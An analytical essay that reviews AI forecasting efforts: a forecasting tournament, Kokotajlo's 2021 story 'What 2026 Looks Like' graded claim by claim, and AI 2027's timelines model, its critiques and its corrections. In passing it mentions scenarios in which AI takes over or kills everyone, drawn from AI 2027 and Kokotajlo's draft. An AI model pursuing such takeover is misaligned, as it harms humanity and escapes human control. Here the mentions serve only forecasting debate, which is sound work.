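People with good records often start from base rates, which are how often something has happened in similar cases. This usually works. The institute partly attributes the success of its no-change formula to the fact that many of its questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. If most questions are like this, someone can earn an excellent score by expecting little to change, and the score won't show whether she can recognise an exception. For example, superforecasters and experts tied overall, although the experts had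 given the four AI results two and a half times as much probability on average.

But forecasters who follow the advice to use base rates still have to choose which ones. According to one team's summary, some of its members estimated training costs by applying a modest multiplier to the cost of current projects, while others followed Cotra in expecting rapid growth until spending was limited by company budgets or a share of GDP. The first group used the recent level of spending as its base rate, and the second used the growth in spending. The first group had some good evidence, since costs seemed to have stayed at around $10 million for a few years, technology companies were cutting budgets, and text for training was running short. Another team calculated that if an earlier trend had continued, the largest training run of 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, far more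 than GPT-3.

That was a good reason to reject the earlier trend, but it didn't justify replacing it with growth of about 9% a year (doubling every 8.4 years). Teams had noticed that rich companies were competing to sell AI and that new products would attract more investment. A sound forecast would have given those arguments enough weight to keep much higher spending well within its range. Instead, the superforecasters' median 95th percentile for 2024 was $70 million, only slightly above what Epoch thought someone had already spent in 2023.

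Hadshar reports a simpler error by some forecasters, who based their predictions of computer prices on outdated figures and so unknowingly predicted that the lowest future price would be higher than the current one. They could have found this mistake in 2022 by looking up the current price. Only 31 or 32 of the 80 superforecasters answered each of the questions she used, and there were too few AI specialists for the institute to analyse them separately.

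The procedure was therefore a defensible way to collect forecasts, but its results didn't deserve special authority on AI. Yudkowsky complains that people in effective altruism gave them that authority, asking why anyone should believe his institute when they could believe certified experts. The superforecasters' record on elections and wars was a reason to listen to them, but not to prefer their 2.3% to the 8.6% given by the specialists, who did no worse on the tournament's own questions.

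### What the tournament added

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, defended the tournament in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that both groups might be wrong, but that people can discuss their disagreements more easily when they start from a set of probabilities. The tournament provided these and the reasons behind them, which let Hadshar trace the gap between Cotra and the superforecasters mainly to spending growth and computer prices, and let a commenter check Yudkowsky's figure three years later. The institute also published its forecasters' failures prominently.

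The tournament's most important finding so far may be that participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. The people most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, so the outcomes could do little to show which group forecast better. In the survey for 2025, Epoch similarly found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later. One explanation is that some people with long timelines also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, but think the scores are little help in predicting when machines will replace workers.

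This limits how much anyone can learn by testing a timeline model on near-term questions. Such questions can reveal a bad input, as they did with training costs, but they can't distinguish between two views that make the same predictions for the next two years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends more tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to extend the tournaments' success to distant questions.

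The next large group of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the odds will shift by a factor of 9 in favour of the experts, compared with a factor of less than 1.1 in favour of the superforecasters if he doesn't.

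## "What 2026 Looks Like": an accurate story without a formal model

On 6 August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo posted an imagined history of AI from 2022 to 2026 on LessWrong. It contained no equations, no spreadsheet and no date for AGI, but it turned out to be rather accurate. A year later, the tournament's superforecasters used a careful procedure and underestimated AI.

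Kokotajlo (2021) wrote *What 2026 looks like* one year at a time. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and so on. He argued that writing out a concrete case can teach the writer that something is more or less plausible than it seemed. He also thought that most serious discussion of the future was too abstract, focusing on questions such as when transformative AI would become affordable, and that most stories are written backwards from an ending, which is not how events unfold. He worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that wanted a collection of such stories for discussing strategy, and he hoped other people would write some.

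He warned readers that he had made up a lot of the story and expected the world to "diverge quickly" from it. Critics who fault him for this should first show a story they wrote in 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate.

The story did rely on some modelling. Kokotajlo says in a note that he basically used Cotra's forecast for the falling cost of training, with progress about 50% faster in the near term. The note is better evidence of her influence on him than his later recollections, because he wrote it at the time.

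### The gradings

The most systematic grading is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), by a LessWrong user called Jonny, who listed 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and scored each 0 if clearly wrong, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if clearly right.

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
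| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The post gives totals of 8 and 6 for the last two columns, which don't match its yearly figures.) Overall, 54% of the claims were right, but the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. Jonny thought the technical claims were more accurate than those about society, and that Kokotajlo had, if anything, underestimated AI's abilities.

Jonny also rated each claim's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim that no trend pointed to. He then multiplied the two ratings. A wrong claim scores zero whatever its difficulty, so a forecaster loses nothing by adding long shots. The exercise took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition.

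For comparison, the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the following year and grades them publicly. It counts 33 of 69 as hits, or 48%. The gap between 48% and 54% could easily be due to chance. Kokotajlo was predicting up to three years further ahead, but Jonny's list includes vague claims such as "The hype is building", while the review aims for falsifiable predictions.

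Two other gradings are less formal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says of Kokotajlo that "He got it all right", but also lists several things he got wrong. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the story with Kokotajlo for the magazine Asterisk. None of the three gradings is fully independent. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is a co-author of AI 2027, and Jonny changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, another co-author, who didn't check them all. Still, all three gradings report serious misses.

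### The claims, year by year

These are the main claims, with verdicts that draw on the gradings and on later events.

| Year | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies tune language models into chatbots that are fun but unreliable | Right |
| 2023 | Training the biggest models costs hundreds of millions of dollars | Probably too high |
| 2023 | Revenue repays the training cost within about a year | Right |
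| 2024 | Nobody trains a substantially bigger model | Disputed |
| 2024 | The hype fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | Disputed |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong |
| 2024 | The US and China are in a chip battle, with export controls | Right, though the controls came in 2022 |
| 2024 | Models write notes to themselves but are easily distracted | Broadly right |
| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda and censorship divide the internet into separate territories | Wrong |
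| 2025 | Developers make models run longer before answering, instead of making them bigger | Broadly right |
| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts | Happened in 2022, with a catch |
| 2026 | AI assistants do serious economic work | Right |
| 2026 | Assistants play video games with their users | Wrong |
| 2026 | Chatbots talk at length about their feelings and desires | Too vague to judge |
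| 2026 | AI has not accelerated world economic growth | Too early to judge |

Collier credits Kokotajlo with predicting training costs above $100 million in 2023. Kokotajlo wrote "hundreds of millions", and Epoch estimated that the largest run that year cost $60 million. His revenue claim proved more accurate, since OpenAI's revenue was about $2 billion a year by the end of 2023.

The graders disagree about model size. Jonny thought the story's most impressive predictions included no bigger models in 2024 and a figure of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest training run. Collier thinks developers did train some bigger models. Jonny first supported the FLOP figure with a model that had used 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a commenter suggested Grok-2, at 3 × 10²⁵, as a better match. But the prediction was about the *largest* run, and one run of roughly the right size doesn't show that nobody did a larger one.

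Jonny listed the prediction that hype would fade as one of the worst, while a commenter found it "completely on the money". The part about slowing growth looks wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualised revenue of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, about three times what OpenAI alone had a year earlier.

Even the prediction of a chip battle can be judged in several ways. Alexander counts it as an error because the US restricted exports in late 2022, while Collier considers it a good prediction with the wrong date. But Kokotajlo wrote only that the US and China "are in" such a battle in 2024, which was true.

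His best prediction was probably that developers would run models for longer. He expected models to write a "stream of consciousness" for their own use, which is now usually called chain of thought. He also expected developers to arrange several models into "bureaucracies" whose members check each other's work, now called agent frameworks. One of Alexander's critics argued that this is the new paradigm Yudkowsky was expecting. If so, "What 2026 Looks Like" had already described it in 2021.

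### Right date, wrong route

In the story, developers train a language model to play Diplomacy, a game in which players negotiate alliances and betray each other, and a year later they use the same technique to build AI assistants. In reality, an AI called Cicero was playing Diplomacy well by late 2022, although Kokotajlo told Collier that it matched people only when they didn't know they were facing an AI. Useful assistants came later, from training on mathematics, programming and web research. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, agents were still struggling to find widespread use in mid-2025.

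If Kokotajlo had been right about the route to assistants, they should have arrived around 2023. He got the date right because two errors cancelled, one about how long Diplomacy would take and the other about what would follow from it. Mitchell's climate projection similarly got the temperature right through two errors that cancelled. Kokotajlo says he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

He was wrong about video games because he hadn't worked out the economics. Processing live video is very expensive for a language model, and a chatbot that could play Minecraft wouldn't bring in much more money. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 first finished Pokémon Red, an old and slow game, only in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps. He might have caught this mistake in 2021 with even a crude model of costs and revenue.

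Kokotajlo's largest miss was on propaganda. He expected political campaigns and governments to train models on what changes people's opinions, and the internet to split into territories with their own censors. His story also had Mormons building a Christian internet with its own email and payment system. He told Collier that he had basically missed on this, then added that the effect might be exactly as big as he said without anyone noticing. That may be true, but then it is hard to see what could have counted against the prediction.

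Other claims are vague in ways that help the author. The story mentions AI persuasion in the lead-up to "Harris' election" in 2024. This could mean an election she ran in, in which case Kokotajlo named the candidate three years early, or one she won, in which case he was wrong.

The growth claim is vague in another way. Canisius University's *Economic and Market Update* (2026) reports projected AI spending of $650 billion for 2026, almost 2% of GDP, and predicts that it will affect growth. Kokotajlo counts his growth claim as a slight underestimate of AI. But that claim was about how AI *products* would affect the *world* economy, not how building data centres in America would.

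### What the accuracy proves

christyjestin (2025), in *On AI 2027*, admits that he would normally have laughed at such a forecast, and read it only because Kokotajlo had made similar predictions in 2021. This is a sensible way to choose what to read, but it means that forecasters whose stories went wrong lose their audience, and the survivors look more skilled than they are.

How much this matters depends on how many people tried. If each story has a 2% chance of turning out this well by luck, the chance that at least one does is 18% with ten stories and 87% with a hundred. Nobody seems to have counted the attempts from 2021, but there were probably few of this length and detail. Kokotajlo quotes Shlegeris asking for such a year-by-year account and saying he didn't know how to write one. So selection is a weaker objection to this story than it will be to whichever scenario from 2025 looks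 best in 2029, because many more people now publish predictions. *2025 in AI predictions* collects a good number of them. One was that AI would score 75% on a test called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but the best score was 37.2%.

More seriously, the claims aren't independent. Most of the successful ones follow from a single idea, that language models would keep improving and people would pay to use them. Someone who accepted this in 2021 could have predicted the chatbots, revenue, investment and assistants from it. With an average correlation of only 0.2, Jonny's 35 claims carry about as much information as four or five independent ones. The failures are related too, since the propaganda claims shared an assumption about how eagerly institutions would use the technology. A grader who split that part of the story into more claims would have found a lower percentage correct.

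That single idea was still a good one, and most people didn't hold it. Thane (2025), a LessWrong user, asked whether Kokotajlo had made unusually good predictions or had paid attention to the right things when few others did, then extrapolated. Kokotajlo replied that he knew no other way to make good predictions. He recalled that acquaintances at Anthropic and OpenAI had told him the story seemed "about right". If so, its accuracy supports what a small group of insiders believed in 2021, and is only partly evidence of Kokotajlo's own judgment. It also suggests his advantage will be smaller now that so many people are watching the same trends.

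The story's success is even weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. In a later comment, Kokotajlo said that his median was about 2029 when he wrote it, and that AI takes over in his unfinished draft of the 2027 section. He suspected that many readers who expected AGI more than twenty years later had found the published part reasonable without seeing where it led. One reader, who expected AGI in the mid-2030s and its larger effects in the 2050s or 2060s, replied that he disagreed. Kokotajlo asked for objections to the years up to 2026, but the argument that followed was about whether tiny self-copying machines could take Mercury apart. Like the tournament's short-run questions, the story's accuracy up to 2026 does little to show whether a median of 2029 is better than one of 2045.

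### Can readers check a story?

Those readers' reactions also show that a story can hide the reasoning behind it. Anyone who changes an assumption in Cotra's spreadsheet can see the date move. Kokotajlo later described his story as flesh on a skeleton of trends and models, but he published little of that underlying work, so readers couldn't see that it implied a date of 2027.

In "What 2026 Looks Like", better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a giant model by a factor of ten between 2020 and 2025, or about 1.6-fold a year. At Epoch's estimate of threefold a year, the gain would be about 240-fold. The story therefore underestimates algorithmic progress, as Cotra did, though by less, and none of the gradings mentions this. It also doesn't say when the biggest models grew, which a spreadsheet would have required. They have about half a trillion parameters in 2023, nothing substantially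 bigger appears in 2024, and in 2025 they already have "trillions", although making them bigger is no longer fashionable.

However, the story gave critics far more to check than a median does. Within four years Jonny could mark seven of its claims wrong, while someone who says only "2050" can't be shown wrong about the date for decades. Dated details also let readers see which part of a worldview failed. Kokotajlo can now say that he overestimated how fast companies build chip factories, and he no longer expects games to matter much for training.

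This exposure would have been greater if he had attached probabilities. Instead, he disowned the details in advance, so nobody can tell whether he was 90% or 30% confident that propaganda would split the internet. Setting the grading rules early helps even without probabilities. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for another long AI forecast, states beforehand what evidence would reverse each of its verdicts.

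### What it led to

Kokotajlo argues that stories complement ordinary forecasts because they raise questions that nobody has thought to ask. For example, he says he considered what chatbots would come to say about themselves only because he had reached that point in the plot. He expected companies to start with chatbots that deny having feelings, and users to find this boring. He now thinks he was partly right, but gave too much weight to market forces.

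The story most clearly influenced his own later work. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI hired him a year after he published it, and he did not publish the promised continuation while he worked there. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write it. The result was AI 2027. Its introduction, as quoted by Manuel in *AI 2027*, says it was informed in part by "previous forecasting successes".

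Those successes only partly support trusting AI 2027. Kokotajlo told Thane that the 2021 story mostly followed ordinary trends in AI's abilities, whereas AI 2027 follows them for about two years and then has AI rapidly accelerating its own development. christyjestin adds that small timing errors could matter a great deal when the predicted events are so near. Being three years off on Diplomacy does little harm to a story about the early 2020s, but AI 2027 came out in April 2025, and a three-year error would be longer than the time it predicts before that acceleration.

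## AI 2027: judging a forecast before its date

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025. Most readers know it as a month-by-month story, which Scott Alexander wrote up. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AIs to speed up its own research. The AIs become superhuman programmers in March 2027, and by the end of that year there is superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best people at almost all mental work. AI then automates the whole economy within a year or two. In one of the story's two endings, AI kills everyone.

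Kokotajlo had published little of the reasoning behind "What 2026 Looks Like". With "AI 2027", he and his co-authors published five research supplements. One forecasts when superhuman programmers will arrive and includes code that anyone can run. The supplements are the better place to look for mistakes, because the authors never expected every detail of the story to come true. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to one detail, the exact goal that the AI ends up with.

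### The timelines model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when a leading AI company will have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. Specifically, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies of the AI for each of its human research engineers, with each copy working 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

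The forecast's simpler method extrapolates METR's time horizons. In March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. Jurkovic's central estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a month and a half, and Lifland's was ten years. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work timed against the best people, but he set a much higher bar for METR's tests because they are less demanding. Assuming a working year of 2,000 hours, it takes about 10 doublings to get from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's target and about 16 to get to Lifland's.

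They then estimated how long a doubling takes. METR had found about 7 months over 2019–2025 and about 3.5 months since 2024, and they settled on 4.5. They also had to decide whether that time would stay the same. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% longer. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. If each doubling takes 10% less time, growth is faster than exponential, and n doublings take

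4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

| | Jurkovic's target (1.5 months) | Lifland's target (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed | 10 | 16.3 |
| Time if doublings stay at 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| Time if each takes 10% less than the last | 29 months | 37 months |

The choice of curve moves Lifland's date by three years. AI 2027 then added about four months for making the superhuman coder fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models internally than they release. Finally, it assumed that AI would speed up AI research before the superhuman coder arrived, which made the dates earlier.

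Lifland preferred a more complicated method, which starts with a guess at when AI will match the best human on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research tasks. It then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between that test and the real job, such as working on enormous codebases or without automatic feedback. At the 2024 pace of progress, the central estimates for these gaps add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for forecasters at the company FutureSearch. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch endorses this method as clever, though its own median date is in the 2030s.

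### A most likely year

These were the median dates for a superhuman coder in April 2025.

| Forecaster | Time-horizon method | RE-Bench and gaps | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | – | 2032 | 2033 |

The overall forecasts include factors that neither method covers, such as geopolitics, and Lifland also allowed for the chance that his models were wrong. None of the overall medians is 2027. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 by then, and Lifland's was 2031.

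The year in the title was roughly the authors' mode, the single most likely year. The mode comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose someone gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2025, 12% in 2026, 16% in 2027, 12% in 2028 and 8% in 2029, and spreads the other 47% over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50%. She thinks there is an 84% chance that the event won't happen in 2027.

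The title also reflects Kokotajlo's median forecast, which was 2027 when the group began its first draft in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because the gaps argument convinced him, although he suspected he found it convincing because recent events had already changed his intuitions.

### The curve under attack

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published the most detailed criticism of the model, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He says he had been happy to wait for the predictions to fail until he saw how far they were spreading, and he then went through the code.

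He mainly criticized the faster-than-exponential curve. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, so even an infinite number of doublings takes only 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon before the end of 2028, whatever the starting horizon or target. If AI in March 2025 could only do tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, it would need another 36 doublings. These would take more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each, but on the shrinking schedule they delay reaching Lifland's target by only eight months. When a Reddit user tried this starting point in the full simulation, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, with a median of 2035.

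This is a serious defect in a model that is supposed to extend a measurement. Lifland answered that the starting horizon and the chance of this kind of growth aren't independent, so someone who enters a tiny horizon should also lower that chance. That is reasonable, but the original code didn't make this adjustment, so users had to know to make it themselves.

titotal also thought the authors had hardly justified the curve. They gave these arguments for it:

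- Going from one-month to two-month tasks seems to take less extra skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this, since an amateur can do a week's job by following tutorials, while a year's job takes experience.
- Doublings had become faster since 2024. But a one-off improvement in training, or a switch to a faster constant rate, would have the same effect.
- Companies were releasing models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this makes progress look faster than it really is, so it counts against the curve.
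- An AGI should perhaps have an infinite horizon. The authors themselves weren't willing to rely on this.

Even if growth is faster than exponential, these arguments don't justify choosing 10% as the rate, or this curve over any other. titotal fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's 11 data points, and the fits looked almost equally good. One curve gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data to trust. Their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

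His last group of objections concerned the past. When he ran the model backwards, AI progress in 2025 came out about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. Once titotal included this speed-up, the central version of the faster curve didn't match METR's historical data at all. He also noticed that the graph the authors had been showing the public didn't come from their model. According to its caption, for example, each doubling got 15% easier, not 10% as in the model.

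*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of titotal's critique, but argues that in several places he demands too close a match with past data. He was clearly too harsh on one point. The forecasters had fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores after choosing its ceiling themselves. titotal objected that a free fit would put the ceiling near the current score, so that AI would never match the best human. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that METR's reference solutions already score about twice as much, so a ceiling that low makes no sense. However, titotal was right that the simulation doesn't use the fitted curve. The forecasters entered their own guesses for when AI would match the best human, and Lifland agreed that they should have made this clearer.

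### What the authors changed

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They admitted that the public graph didn't represent the model, dropped the argument about release dates, and accepted that the RE-Bench step might not belong in the model. They kept their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They first wrote that the criticism wouldn't move their overall median much, then crossed this out and wrote that it plausibly would.

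Lifland had already revised the model in May, after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest change accounted better for diminishing returns to research. The median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the other. He also let the chance of faster-than-exponential growth rise with the time horizon instead of fixing it at the start. titotal found this odd, because if the faster growth began only later, the recent uptick in METR's data could no longer be evidence for it. The authors replied that their argument for faster growth is strongest for very long tasks.

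A worse mistake came to light in December 2025. The model requires a value for how much AI speeds up research at each point on the way to a superhuman coder. Suppose this multiplier is 1.1 now and will be 8.5 at the end. Only the *extra* speed was meant to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point. The code instead made the whole multiplier grow exponentially, which gives 3.06. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, this changed the median by about nine months.

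titotal's backward run had already found a symptom of this error. The formula that the authors intended can never give a multiplier below 1, however far back it is run, because AI tools that don't exist yet can't slow research down. The formula in the code does fall below 1, which is why it made research in 2022 look so slow. titotal blamed an unjustified equation and didn't identify the bug. But when Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in June, they said they hadn't had time to look deeply into this section, and that the speed-up seemed reasonable intuitively. Checking the model against the past, as he had done, would have served them better than intuition.

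The same month, the group replaced the whole model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old models did, in significant part because it assumes that AI will speed up research less before then. The new model still used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute that milestone needs. By August 2026 the group had lost confidence in this method as well. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists "huge weaknesses" in it: it is unclear what horizon would correspond to automated coding, or whether any finite one would, and people disagree strongly about how much faster than exponentially horizons will grow.

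Kokotajlo and his coauthors now prefer to extrapolate *uplift*, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2, expects the excess over 1 to double every five months, and thinks coding is fully automated at an uplift of about 20. Going from an excess of 1 to one of 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts full automation in the spring of 2028. This target is easier to estimate than the previous one, which was somewhere between weeks and centuries, but current uplift is hard to measure. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4, whereas METR's study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR itself considered too low.

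Kokotajlo found it encouraging that uplift, time horizons and company revenue all led to about the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because he chose the parameters for each and ran them through the same model. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but admit they may have been biased towards their existing views.

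### Is a corrected model a sound one?

These corrections don't make the April 2025 model sound at the time. The bug, the mislabelled graph and the argument that pointed the wrong way were there on the day of publication, and someone could have found them. Lifland's overall forecast holds up better than his model. The model's median was December 2028, but he gave 2030 because his instinct was to allow for unknown problems. He now says he is glad he did and that 2030 looks more right. His judgment that the model deserved only limited trust was sound, though readers who went straight to the graphs could easily have missed it.

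The AI 2027 team mainly defended their timelines model as the "least bad" one available, and said that publishing it let others criticise it and build on it. A commenter under titotal's critique objected that the technical details were free parameters the team had tuned to fit their intuitions, and that an analysis "isn't graded on a curve". He gave weight to the intuitions of people with a good record, but thought they were a different kind of evidence from an extrapolation. Lifland accepted that he had probably tuned the parameters somewhat without meaning to, and that having so many was a reason to distrust the model.

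Another participant thought that critics had misunderstood the model's purpose. He believed that the authors already had general arguments for expecting powerful AI soon, wrote scenarios based on them, and used the model to check that the scenarios didn't depart wildly from existing trends. If so, the model had a more modest purpose than its presentation implied, and served it adequately. But it is then hard to explain why Kokotajlo moved his median later largely because of the model, since that means he used it to revise his views and not just to illustrate them.

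titotal offered no rival model, just as Yudkowsky hadn't when he criticised Cotra. He advised people to choose plans that would work under extreme uncertainty, and objected most to people making life decisions on the strength of "shoddy toy models". *The practical value of flawed models* responds to him on that point while calling the critique phenomenal. Its author had looked at the code too, and had set the probability of the faster curve to about zero because it seemed suspicious. Lifland says that with this setting there is still more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Someone who only wants to know whether to prepare for that can therefore use the model without settling the argument about the curve.

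The record since April 2025 is much better evidence of contribution. Because the authors published their code, strangers could find errors in it within weeks, and readers can trace each of the main corrections to a particular part of the model. Wimsatt's condition for a useful false model is that people can locate its errors and replace the faulty part, and AI 2027 met it more fully than Cotra's anchors did. Most of the people who replaced parts were the original authors, though, so it is less clear how much anyone else has built on the work.

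### What METR's data can settle

METR has kept measuring time horizons, so part of the model can be checked against later data. Its 2025 paper found that they had doubled every 207 days since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time at 89 days for the data since 2024. The model's central figure was 4.5 months, or about 137 days, so on recent data Lifland and Jurkovic underestimated the speed.

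Even without acceleration, the difference moves the forecast date by about five years. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, a time horizon that doubles every 89 days reaches Lifland's ten-year target in early 2029, while one that doubles every 207 days reaches it in mid-2034.

The measurements can't yet show whether doublings are speeding up steadily, as the disputed curve assumes, or switched to a faster constant rate in 2024. METR warned in May 2026 that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at a 50% success rate was about an hour, only about four doublings below that limit. On the model's central numbers, four doublings take 18 months at a constant rate and 15.5 months if each takes 10% less time than the last. The difference grows to three years over the 16 doublings to Lifland's target.

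Another problem is that METR's tasks are well specified and usually come with a way to check the answer. A participant in the discussion of titotal's critique pointed out that other kinds of work, such as writing or graphic design, would give very different curves. So even with a perfectly measured trend, forecasting when AI can do a company's research would require further assumptions.

### Grading a scenario halfway through

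In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They compared the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. If a measure takes eight months to reach a level that it reaches in six months in the scenario, the pace is 6/8, or 75%. Overall, the AI Futures Project put the pace at about 65%, and judged that most predictions without numbers were on schedule.

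The results varied a lot between measures. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months after a company in the scenario reached that figure. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Faulty tests may prevent even a perfect model from scoring much above 84%, so 85% was probably unattainable from the start.

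Time horizons show how much a forecast's grade can depend on what the grader compares reality with. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 66% of the pace in the faulty public graph. Someone relying on the graph would conclude that AI was well behind schedule, even though running the model's code would have shown that it was on time.

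The 65% also depends on how the graders combined their results. They averaged over categories of prediction, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the kind of average. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which was mostly on pace, and averaging over predictions gives that category more weight. Suppose those seven were exactly on pace and the other eight, in four categories, were all at 55%. The average would be 76% over predictions but 64% over the five categories.

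The graders preferred categories because they are more uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than about how much computing power there will be. That is a good reason, and the choice gave their own forecast a lower score than the 84% they could have reported to flatter it.

The AI Futures Project gave its harshest grade to the forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research. It had lowered its estimate of what the speed-up was in early 2025, partly because a METR trial found that AI tools had slowed down experienced programmers, so its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the beginning. The project says the grade is arguably unfair, because there was real progress during the year from a lower starting point. This grade still matters most, since the story's events in 2027 depend on AI accelerating its own development.

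In August 2026 the group raised its estimate from 65% to between 70% and 90%, with about 75% as Kokotajlo's working figure. It also stopped grading the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and graded companies' internal research speed-up separately from the public one. These changes may be sensible, but they make it hard to tell how much of the rise reflects faster progress. AI 2027's largest error was about how much the public would care about AI. The group notes that a grader interested only in timelines could leave this error out, since public concern doesn't make AI improve faster.

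The predictions without numbers had become less accurate too. The authors thought the early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", was very close to the truth, but that mid-2026 was more of a miss. China hadn't merged its AI projects into one, and the leading American companies were less secure than in the story.

Dividing the number of months the story takes to reach an event by the pace gives the event's projected time after publication. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication.

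| Pace | Months after April 2025 | Superhuman coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23 | March 2027 |
| 90% | 26 | Mid-2027 |
| 75% | 31 | Autumn 2027 |
| 65% | 35 | March 2028 |

The group's own date for a 75% pace is mid-2027, but that date is for a somewhat weaker milestone, which it calls an automated coder. In February the group also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff. With that adjustment, a 65% pace puts the rise from automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030, instead of between late 2027 and mid-2029.

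Such dates assume that a lag in the easy part of the forecast carries over to the hard part. Mechanize, whose founders expect AGI later than Lifland does, considers benchmarks a poorer guide to AGI than he does, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. If Mechanize is right, benchmark scores could rise on the scenario's schedule while the superhuman coder does not arrive.

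The authors' median dates for AGI have moved in both directions since AI 2027 was published. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. In August, a reader noted that Kokotajlo's was less than two and a half years away, which puts it in early 2029 at the latest. Anyone who graded his April 2025 forecast by his later opinions would have marked it down in January and up again in August, even though nobody yet knew when AGI would arrive.

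Even when the date arrives, it may not be clear whether the forecast was right. In August the authors said their forecasts now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. If a government or company slows development, a judge will have to estimate when the milestone would otherwise have come.

### The title

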